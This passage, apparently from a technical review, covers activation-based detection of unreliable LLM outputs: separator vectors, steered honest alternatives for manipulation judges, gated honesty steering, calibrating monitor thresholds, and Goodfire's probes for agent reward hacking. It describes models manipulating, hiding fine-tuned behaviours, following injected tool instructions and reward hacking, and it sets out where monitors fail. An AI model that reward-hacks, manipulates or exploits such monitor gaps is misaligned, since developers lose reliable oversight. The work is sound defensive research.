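The two measures fit together neatly in the mathematics. Let $z$ be the covariance-corrected projection score, measured in standard deviations from the reference mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance then splits into

$$D(h)^2=z(h)^2+D_{\perp}(h)^2,\qquad z(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}}$$

where $D_{\perp}$ covers all the variation that the projection ignores. A high $z$ means that the activation resembles the known kind of error, and a high $D_{\perp}$ means that it is unusual in some other way. In thousands of dimensions, $z^2$ makes up very little of $D^2$, so the distance can't replace the projection.

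Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this division of labour. In the guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance gave the largest relative improvements for failures far from that line, such as insecure code. But relative improvement exaggerates the gain when the guard model alone catches almost nothing. In Gemma, detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is an infinite relative improvement, but detection of jailbreaks rose by far the most in percentage points.

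The combination's usefulness for detecting wrong answers depends on how much more often the model is wrong on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose that 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and that a distance alarm flags all of them and no others. If the model gets 40% of the unfamiliar inputs wrong and 10% of the familiar ones, the alarm catches 31% of all errors, and a flagged answer is four times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. If the error rate is 10% for both, the alarm gives no information about errors, and 90% of the answers it flags are correct.

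Adding the scores, as Feng and colleagues do, is convenient when the only possible response is to block an answer, but separate thresholds preserve more information. If the projection score is high on a familiar input, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the answer. If the distance is high, a low projection score isn't reassuring, because the detector may not work on inputs of that kind. The operator could then send the answer to a slower check, such as a search for supporting sources, and add it to the reference data if it proves acceptable.

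## How else can steering help to detect unreliable outputs?

The scores described so far use activations that the model computes anyway, without changing them. Steering vectors can help detection more actively by changing the activations before a detector reads them, generating bad answers to train an ordinary detector, or generating a more honest answer to compare with the original. A projection score can also trigger steering only where it seems necessary.

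| Use | What goes in | What the vector changes | What gets scored | Extra cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separating vector | A question and the finished answer | Activations in a second pass over the same text | The final activation in that second pass | Most of a second pass |
| Steered training data | Prompts, before the detector is in use | The text of the bad examples | The finished answer, by a separate detector | One pass through the detector |
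| Steered alternative | A prompt and the original answer | A second answer to the same prompt | The original answer, by a judge that sees both | A second generation and a judge call |
| Gated steering | Each token's activation | Only activations on the wrong side of a boundary | Each token's projection | Almost nothing |

### Training a vector to pull answers apart

A projection score works only if the activations for right and wrong answers already differ along the chosen direction. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) train a vector to increase this separation, called the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). The model first generates its answer without the vector, so the answer doesn't change. It then processes the question and answer again, with the TSV added to every token's activation at one layer. The detector uses the last token's activation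 after the final layer.

Adding the TSV shifts all the activations at that layer by the same amount, so it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones there. The separation comes from the later layers, which are nonlinear. Suppose a later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and one coordinate is −3 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one. Without the TSV, both become 0. If the TSV raises both by 2, they become −1 and 1, and the layer outputs 0 and 1, so the two answers can still be distinguished.

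The detector scales the final activation to length one, giving $r$, and compares it with two prototypes, $\mu_T$ for truthful answers and $\mu_H$ for hallucinated ones:

$$P(\text{truthful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\mu_T-\mu_H)\cdot r}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 10. This is still a projection, onto the difference between the prototypes, but the activation is one that the TSV has altered. Training has two stages:

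1. **Labelled answers.** Gradient descent adjusts the TSV to make the correct labels of 32 or 64 answers more probable. After each step, each prototype moves slightly towards the current average of its class.
2. **Unlabelled answers.** The detector gives provisional labels to other answers from the same model, keeping the share of hallucinations the same as among the labelled ones. The 128 answers with the most confident labels join the training set, and training continues.

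The provisional labels of these 128 answers were 95% correct on TruthfulQA and 89% correct on TriviaQA. Park and colleagues emphasise that they needed only 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA. But they also used 100 question–answer pairs for validation, including to choose the layer for each dataset, so the true requirement is closer to 132.

They tested the method on answers that the models wrote themselves and applied every competing method to the same test questions. The studies of supplied answers lacked this comparison. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

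| Dataset | TSV | Neural-network probe, all training labels | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.782 | 0.594 |
| TriviaQA | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.687 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.682 |
| Natural Questions | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.607 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the TSV outperformed the probe on three of the four datasets but scored lower on TriviaQA, with 0.798 against the probe's 0.820. The scores depend partly on how Park and colleagues decided which answers were true. For their main results, they used an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. When they used GPT-4o to judge the answers instead, the TSV's AUROC for Llama on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751, which was still higher than the probe's.

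Without the TSV, the same prototype classifier scored only 0.52 on TruthfulQA, but this comparison probably exaggerates the vector's contribution. The prototypes start at random and keep 99% of their old value at each update, so they are still mostly random after the first stage's 20 updates. A classifier based on them would do badly even if the unsteered activations separated the classes well. The probe scored 0.782 on those activations, so they did contain much of the information.

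A TSV trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA. That is good transfer, but both datasets consist of short factual questions, and Park and colleagues used the same prompt for both. Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors did much worse on TriviaQA after being trained on mathematics and medical questions.

### Making bad examples for an ordinary detector

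Steering can also help build a detector that doesn't use the answering model's activations. A developer can train a classifier on finished text, but this requires many examples of bad outputs, which well-behaved models rarely produce. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether steering can produce them.

Steering can also generate training data for a detector. Researchers built steering vectors from 128 contrastive pairs, added them at every layer of OLMo-2-7B, and used the steered model to write one bad response to each training prompt. These responses replaced the real bad examples in the training data, while the real good examples stayed. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on this data to answer whether a response was bad, and tested it on real responses. The detection score is the probability that Mistral gives to "yes".

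On RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting unfaithfulness to a supplied text, a detector trained on real examples from the dataset had an AUROC of 0.768. Training on bad examples that OLMo was instructed to write gave 0.620, and training on the best steered examples gave 0.697, about halfway between the other two results. The steered result is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 28 settings on the test data.

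The best strength was usually neither the weakest nor the strongest, but it depended on how they built the vector.

| Steering strength | Difference in means, scaled to length one | Difference in means, unscaled | Average of all four methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| 0.6 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.663 |
| 0.8 | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.631 |
| 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.569 | 0.617 |

On average, the AUROC peaks at a strength of 0.6, but the rise before the peak is small enough to be noise. The fall at high strengths is clearer. It was large for hallucination, where raising the strength of the unscaled vector from 0.4 to 1.0 lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.645.

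Stronger steering increases "success", the study's term for how obvious the intended fault is, but it also tends to make the text less coherent and the responses more alike. A detector can separate the bad examples from the good ones by their garbled or repetitive wording, in which case it will miss fluent errors in real text. On unfaithfulness, success alone correlated at −0.57 with the detector's AUROC.

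Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a strength by the harmonic mean of success ($S$), coherence ($C$) and diversity ($D$), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{3}{1/S+1/C+1/D}$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25, while three scores of 0.6 give 0.6, so one very low score pulls the combined score down sharply. The combined score is a rough guide at best. On unfaithfulness, its correlation with AUROC was only 0.10 to 0.27 with steering at every layer, depending on the measure of diversity, but 0.62 to 0.65 with steering at a single layer.

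Good settings were also uncommon. Across unfaithfulness, hallucination, sycophancy and toxicity, steered examples beat prompted ones in 29 of 112 runs, or 41 of 136 with the single-layer runs included. None of these successes were on toxicity.

The detector may partly learn to recognise OLMo's style, because every bad example comes from OLMo and every good one from the original data. Adding good responses from unsteered OLMo to the training data might reduce this confound. The method also needs 456 labelled examples, half of them bad, to build and tune the vectors.

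### Giving a judge an honest alternative

Many developers use a language model to judge other models' answers. A judge that sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, so subtle manipulation is hard to spot. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) give the judge a second answer for comparison, which they generate by steering the model that wrote the first.

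They find the vector from a single example. They give Gemma-2-2B-it a prompt that provokes manipulation and use gradient descent to adjust a vector at layer 10 to maximize the probability of an honest answer. To check one of Gemma's answers, they add this vector and have Gemma respond to the same prompt again. The judge rates both answers for manipulation from 0 to 10, but they use only its rating of the original.

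For the test, Gemma answered 40 questions in each of 13 categories of manipulation, such as claiming false credentials or inventing scarcity. It answered each question once normally and once when instructed to manipulate. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four categories where the two answers did not differ reliably. In the other nine, annotators rated the instructed answer as more manipulative than the normal one 92% of the time, and more manipulative than its steered alternative 89% of the time. The annotators often disagreed about individual answers, so their labels are more reliable on average than for any single answer.

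The alternative raised GPT-4.1's average AUROC over the nine categories from 0.893 to 0.946 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.859 to 0.929. The next table pools the categories and adds a sycophancy test, in which Gemma commented on poems that the user claimed to like.

| Judge and task | Original answer only | With steered alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
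| GPT-4.1, sycophancy | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, sycophancy | 0.709 | 0.848 |

The weakest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, did worse on manipulation when it saw the alternative. GPT-4.1 also did worse on sycophancy, where the flattery was obvious and the judge had little room to improve. Seeing a second answer can change the judge's rating of the first, so the comparison can hurt as well as help. This counts against Eshuijs and colleagues' argument that unreliable steering is acceptable in auditing because a failed alternative leaves the original assessment intact.

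They also report that the gains came almost entirely from pairs that the judge had ranked wrongly when it saw one answer at a time. On 65 such pairs, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.815. Part of this rise would be expected anyway, since any second attempt with different random errors would look better on pairs picked because the first attempt got them wrong. Such an attempt would also look worse on the pairs that were right the first time, but on those 295 pairs the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.930 to 0.945, which is better evidence that the alternative helped.

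### Using a projection to decide when to steer

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer only the tokens that seem to need it. They gave 50 scenarios to Llama-3.3-70B in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one version of the prompt and to deflect in the other. Logistic regression on the average activation of each reply gave a unit vector $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$, with low projections onto $\hat v$ as the warning sign.

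While the model writes, the method computes each token's projection, $\rho=h\cdot\hat v$. If $\rho$ is at least $m$, it leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it applies one of two corrections:

$$\text{target: } h'=h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

Here $s$ is a projection well inside the honest range and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Let $m = 2$, $s = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$. A token at −1 moves to 5 under either correction. A token at 1.8, just below the boundary, moves to 5 under the target correction but only to 2.2 under the mirror correction.

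Both corrections improved behaviour. On MASK, an honesty benchmark whose prompts encourage dishonesty, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target correction and 75.5% with the mirror. But these results don't show that the gate accurately picks out dishonest tokens. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens come from dishonest replies. A gate that fires on all 1,000 has a false-positive rate of 100%, yet the final replies may all become honest. Steering every token at a fixed strength is equivalent to using such a gate, and at its best settings this restored honesty about as well as the selective methods.

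Tests of general ability provide slightly better evidence, because needless corrections can damage good answers. Fixed steering lowered all three measures of ability. With honesty steering in Llama, the target correction also lowered ability, which Herbster and colleagues attribute to false alarms. They had fitted the honesty boundary to truthful and evasive replies, but a typical answer to a benchmark question is neither. Activations from ordinary tasks scored below or around this boundary, so the gate classified many of them as dishonest.

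The mirror correction preserved ability best, but this doesn't show that it raised fewer false alarms, because it uses the same kind of boundary and makes only small changes to tokens near that boundary. Measuring the gate's accuracy would require switching off the correction and comparing the gate's decisions with labelled answers.

Their steering helped more directly with detection in AuditBench, where an investigating agent tries to uncover behaviours that fine-tuned models have learned to hide. With this honesty steering as a tool, the agent discovered about 80–90% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. Similarly to the work on judges, the evidence is what the model reveals under steering. However, this evidence describes the model as a whole and doesn't flag individual answers as unreliable.

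### Which weaknesses of a fixed direction remain?

Gated steering uses a projection score with a fixed threshold to determine when to steer, so it has all the main weaknesses of projection-based detection. Confounds in the original contrast can trigger it, and the threshold can be wrong for new tasks, as it was for Llama. Because the contrast was between instructed honesty and instructed deflection, the gate may also miss honest mistakes.

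The TSV avoids the mismatch between steering and detecting because its training directly rewards separating correct answers from wrong ones and uses the model's own answers. It still depends on the labelled examples. If wrong answers in that set tend to be longer, training can amplify the effect of length. The best threshold may differ on new data, and fine-tuning the model may require a new TSV.

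A detector trained on steered text doesn't use the steering direction itself, so it can check answers from a closed model and doesn't depend on the coordinates of that model's activations. But confounds in the vector can carry over into the text. For example, if the direction includes formality, the bad examples will be formal, and the detector may learn to flag formal answers.

The steered alternative needs only a vector that changes behaviour, not a projection, and a capable judge may ignore an accidental change in tone. Its main limit is the answering model's knowledge. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, steering it towards honesty will probably produce "Sydney" again, and a judge might take the agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Of the four approaches, only the TSV has been shown to catch such ordinary factual mistakes in a model's own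 short answers.

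## What tests should a detector pass before it is used?

Once an operator sets a threshold and acts on the flags, the share of flags that are correct matters. Suppose 2% of a model's 10,000 answers are unreliable, and a detector catches 90% of the unreliable answers but also flags 5% of the acceptable ones. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 unreliable answers and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, so only 27% of its 670 flags are correct.

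This share is the detector's precision. With a base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and a false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

For the same detector and 10,000 answers, precision depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
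| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Lavi and colleagues' test sets and the main studies of supplied answers had roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, as in the last row. A detector can do very well on such data and still produce mostly false alarms when it is used.

### Why AUROC is not enough

If the scores in this example are Gaussian with equal variance in both classes, the detector has an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it would be just as high if few of the flags were correct. A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but the detector then misses more unreliable answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 73% of the unreliable answers, and 60% of its flags are correct.

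In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fixed thresholds in advance on separate data, then applied them to new cases. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which used both the text and the activations, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. The threshold turned out to be stricter than necessary, flagging only 0.7% of the acceptable requests, because Gao had just 69 acceptable cases for setting it and had to be cautious.

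Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions and the monitor has to predict whether an agent will follow them. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. At the 5% false-alarm setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in up to ten attempts. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was too high for the new data. Other monitors in the same test had thresholds that were too low, producing 19–20% false alarms instead of the intended 10%. The AUROC and the detection rate aren't strictly comparable, because the first is measured on single attempts and the second on whole cases, but an AUROC wouldn't reveal either kind of threshold error.

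### The tests in order

| Step | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define the error and what one alarm covers | A good result on a different problem from the operator's |
| 2. Use separate data for extraction, selection, thresholding and testing | A result that comes from picking the luckiest layer or threshold |
| 3. Label answers that the model wrote itself | A detector that only recognises artificial examples |
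| 4. Compare with random directions, a trained probe, text-only classifiers and output confidence | A score that adds nothing to simpler ones |
| 5. Report each task separately | Recognising the task instead of the error |
| 6. Hold out whole tasks | Dependence on features of the training tasks |
| 7. Test matched confound cases | Dependence on a known confound, such as length |
| 8. Repeat with other prompt templates and random seeds | A lucky choice of wording or sample |
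| 9. Recheck after every model update | A direction or threshold that no longer fits |

An ablation test can add evidence that the model uses the direction, but it can't replace any of these steps.

### Defining the error and dividing the data

"Hallucination" is too broad to be a useful label. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as whether the model knows the person or thing in a question. They also suggest testing whether a detector can locate the incorrect part of an answer. With a workable definition, two people labeling answers separately would usually agree. One example is "the answer contains a claim that the passage does not support".

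The definition should also state what one alarm covers. Gao calculates that if a detector has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a task, each with a 5% probability, 40% of acceptable tasks will trigger at least one. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore needs the false-positive rate per task, not per message or token.

The data needs to be split into four parts: one for computing the direction, one for choosing the layer and other settings, one for setting the threshold, and one for a single final test. Selection needs its own data because the best of many layers can score well by chance. If 40 useless layers were tested on 120 answers, half of them unreliable, each layer's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the layers were independent, the highest AUROC would average about 0.61. Neighbouring layers have similar activations,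 so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

Published results often include some of this inflation. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies difference-in-means scores in diffusion language models, reports the AUROC of the best layer, chosen using the same scores. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 77% at a threshold chosen on the same 120 items. Both papers disclose this, and the figures are acceptable as descriptions of those data, but they are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new data.

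Related items belong in the same part of the train/test split. *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, for instance, keeps all attempts at a problem together in its follow-up experiments. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. After he removed them, the activation monitor did about equally well on the remaining 762, which showed that the overlap had made little difference in that case.

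Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes for Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training, validation and test sets share no prompts. The validation data, which they use to set thresholds, also come from different distributions than the test data. This makes the test harder, but it better represents what happens when users send something the developers did not expect.

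### Labelling the model's own answers

The test set should be a random sample of the model's answers in the intended setting. Lee and colleagues say their claims apply only to controlled pairs of supplied answers, so their high scores are not evidence about answers that a model writes itself.

Random sampling requires many labels when errors are rare. With a base rate of 2%, labelling 10,000 answers yields 200 unreliable ones, enough to measure a 90% detection rate to within about 4 percentage points. Labelling only the flagged answers takes much less work, but it measures the detector's precision and not how many errors it missed. In the example, the 9,330 unflagged answers include 20 unreliable ones, so a random sample of 500 of them would contain about one.

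Labelling mistakes also matter more when errors are rare. If annotators mark 2% of the acceptable answers as unreliable, they add 196 false examples to the 200 real ones, and a perfect detector will seem to catch only 51% of the errors. A second annotator should therefore check every answer that the first marks as unreliable, which here means only 396 extra checks.

A detector needs fewer bad examples for training than for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, using many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positive examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Synthetic examples belong in the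 training data and not in the final test.

### Which simpler methods should it beat?

**Random directions** show how well an arbitrary projection would do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests directions that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and finds that random directions stay near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. A comparison needs more than one random direction, because a single one can score higher by luck, especially on a small test set. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, the best layer's probe scored 0.814, while ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476 with a spread of 0.10.

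A random direction drawn uniformly from the whole space is also a weak baseline, since much of it lies in dimensions where activations hardly vary. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering, adds two stronger baselines. One is a random direction within the eight leading principal components. The other uses the same contrastive pairs but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which keeps the data and the method but removes most of the link to the labels. The signs rarely cancel exactly, so some of the original direction usually remains. With 100 pairs, the remainder is typically about a tenth of the difference in means.

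Beating random directions is a low bar, because a direction that measures length will also beat them if the bad answers are longer.

The steering vector should be compared with **a trained probe**, a regularised logistic regression on the same activations, to show how much information the vector leaves unused. Dubanowska and colleagues found that such probes often matched or beat more complicated hallucination detectors, so a new method's advantage is unclear until it has been compared with one.

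**Text-only classifiers** show whether a detector needs activations. Gao points out that the model computes its activations from the text, so in principle an ideal reader of the same text could do just as well. The practical comparison is with a text classifier that the operator could realistically run. For high-stakes requests, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. On AgentDojo, where the text-based monitor also used forecasts from a larger language model, adding activations did not help. Even simpler classifiers are worth including. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, compares its probes with rules that use only prompt length or special tokens.

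**Output confidence** comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or from asking the model whether its answer is right. This baseline is harder to beat on short answers than on long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), models asked to find their own hallucinations did moderately well on short trivia answers, but their AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. If a detector for short answers only matches the model's own confidence, an operator has little reason to read activations.

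### Tasks, confounds and repeated runs

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend reporting results for each task separately, because on RAGTruth a rule that recognised only the type of task nearly matched the leading detectors. False alarms can also be concentrated in one task. On AgentDojo, both false alarms from Gao's text-based monitor at the 5% setting came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14% in Slack (two of 14 cases). With so few cases, the true Slack rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%, so separate results are useful only if each task has enough cases.

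Holding out whole tasks is a stronger test than holding out individual examples. Dubanowska and colleagues hold out whole tasks even for methods without training, because someone still has to choose their settings. Using held-out data, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a small harmful passage was lost among many harmless tokens. They partly fixed this with new probe designs. One takes the highest score at any token instead of a weighted average, so that harmless text does not dilute the signal.

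Matched confound cases reverse the usual association between a confound and the error. If unreliable answers in the original data are long and formal, the test needs short, informal answers that are wrong and long, formal answers that are correct. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did something similar for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, its probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on words, word sequences or sentence embeddings. The gap is good evidence that the probes used more than the wording. Tests of truth detectors also need to include negated statements, and Dubanowska and colleagues suggest checking other logical rules, such as whether a detector gives the same verdict on "neither A nor B is true" and "A is false and B is false".

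The last test is to repeat the whole procedure with different templates and samples. A difference in means has no random starting point, but it depends on which prompts are averaged. Computing it from many random subsets of the prompts shows how much the direction and the detection rate vary. Trained detectors can also vary with the random seed. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds, particularly for non-linear probes, and used validation data to pick a good one. Picking the best seed on the test data would inflate the result, just as picking the best layer does.

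### How many acceptable answers does a threshold need?

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the few acceptable answers with the highest scores, so a low rate takes a lot of data to establish. Suppose an operator collects $m$ independent acceptable answers and uses their highest score as the threshold. If $\alpha$ is the highest tolerable false-positive rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, then Gao's condition is

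$$(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, this gives 59 answers. Measuring the rate precisely takes many more. The last column below shows how many answers it takes to get a 95% margin of error of one-fifth of the rate, such as ±1 percentage point for a rate of 5%.

| False-positive rate | Minimum to certify the limit | To measure it within a fifth |
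| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | about 860 |
| 5% | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |

The minimum number of acceptable cases is enough to set a safe threshold, but the threshold is then the highest score among them, and the detector may miss many errors. With 372 acceptable cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score and still certify the 5% limit. A test on web-browsing agents had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Setting no threshold is better than reporting zero false alarms from a detector that never flags anything.

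These numbers refer to independent cases, so ten paraphrases of one question don't count as ten. The calculation also assumes that future acceptable answers come from the same distribution as those in the sample, so a certificate for geography questions doesn't cover medical ones.

### Combining several scores

An operator may want to use several scores, such as a projection, a distance from familiar data and the model's own confidence. Flagging an answer when any score crosses its threshold increases false alarms. Four scores that each have a 10% false-positive rate would together flag 34% of acceptable answers if their false alarms were independent, and 40% if they never coincided.

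Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, control the combined rate. They first convert each score to a common scale with the help of a calibration set $C$, made up of prompts that the model answers acceptably. A new prompt's conformal p-value for score $j$ is

$$q_j=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration prompts scoring at least as high}}{1+|C|}$$

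A small value means that few acceptable cases look so suspicious. The method sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the prompt if, for any position $j$ among the $K$ scores,

$$q_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

The sum in the denominator allows for dependence between the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Suppose a prompt's p-values are 0.015, 0.024, 0.028 and 0.30. The first two are above their limits, but the third is below 0.03, so the method flags the prompt because three of its scores are fairly high, even though no single score was extreme enough on its own.

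The method guarantees, with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires new acceptable prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, correct calibration labels, and a large enough calibration set. Under the paper's condition, the settings in the example need about 20,000 calibration prompts for 95% confidence. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1 reduces this to about 2,000 but also lowers the limits to between 0.006 and 0.024, so the method will miss more errors, and the guarantee sets no minimum on the share it catches.

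Li and colleagues tested a combination of semantic entropy and three other scores based on the agreement between 20 sampled answers. They used 1,000 calibration prompts, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee, and tuned the limits empirically to reach a 10% false-alarm rate, so their results measure how well the combination detects errors, not whether the guarantee holds. Across four models, it caught 57–71% of the problem prompts in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and 82–91% in TriviaQA.

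Li and colleagues' method of combining scores beat every individual score in only three of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Its main advantage was consistency. Lexical similarity, which measures shared wording between answers, was the best score for two models on CoQA but caught only 30–57% of the problem prompts in TriviaQA. An operator who doesn't know in advance which score will fail may reasonably accept results slightly worse than the best score's. The method needs only the ranking from each score, so a projection score could be included, but Li and colleagues did not use any activations. Their labels also apply to prompts instead of single answers. A prompt counts as acceptable if at least 18 of its 20 answers share enough wording with a reference answer.

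### Rechecking after every update

Updating a model can invalidate a detector's threshold without changing the detector's AUROC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. They then replaced the model with a later public version, keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

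| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 1% → 15% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% → about 0.05% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The second failure is harder to notice, because users complain about false alarms but not about missed detections. Duan's criteria for deciding whether a probe is out of date depend only on AUROC, and they did not identify a problem in any of the 18 combinations.

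Some of this variation comes from setting the threshold with limited data. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Shire and Kim therefore repeated each measurement with 1,000 random splits of the data, and the largest changes were far too big for limited data to explain.

They also tested a quick check that needs no new labels. If harmless prompts have scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a Gaussian approximation for the share above the threshold $T$ is

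$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With $T = 2.33$, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 1%. If an update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, it becomes 6.4%. In the first group of updates, checking whether this estimate had doubled or halved identified 92% of the cases where the real rate had done so, and wrongly raised an alarm in 10% of the others. The AUROC criteria identified 2%.

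Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine combinations from that group. Resetting the threshold for a detector of wrong answers would first require newly labelled answers from the updated model.

Users' questions also change between updates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that monitors for a rising error rate by combining a few human labels with many judgments from another language model. In a simulation where questions became harder partway through, the method shortened the average time to an alarm while keeping its false-alarm rate below the 15% target. An alarm doesn't assess individual answers, but the operator can use it to decide when to repeat the earlier tests.

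### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors for reward hacking that are close to real use. Reward hacking is when a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, first found a direction by difference in means from simple synthetic code examples. However, the monitors are trained probes, so they don't show that a plain steering vector would work as well.

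Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) across three benchmarks for AI agents. It also reports that the probes caught cases that language-model monitors missed when reading the models' written reasoning, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. The models made these attempts themselves, so they are the right kind of data for step 3. An independent test would carry more weight, since Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

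The number of errors depends heavily on how they are defined. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory despite instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. An operator who cares only about fraudulent solutions might count far fewer cases. The base rate also affects how often a flag is correct. The hypothetical detector from the start of this section would be right in at least 95% of its flags at Goodfire's rates, but in only 15% if 1% of attempts involved reward hacking.

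To see what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measure. But those texts only describe cheating, so the direction might also respond when an agent discusses reward hacking or fixes a flawed test. Such attempts would be good matched cases for step 7.

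Goodfire suggests using the monitors to pause training runs and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating. Detector errors do less harm in the second use, because a developer can inspect the tasks with many flags before changing anything. A score that developers use as a training target may stop tracking the property it was meant to measure.

### Matching the action to the evidence

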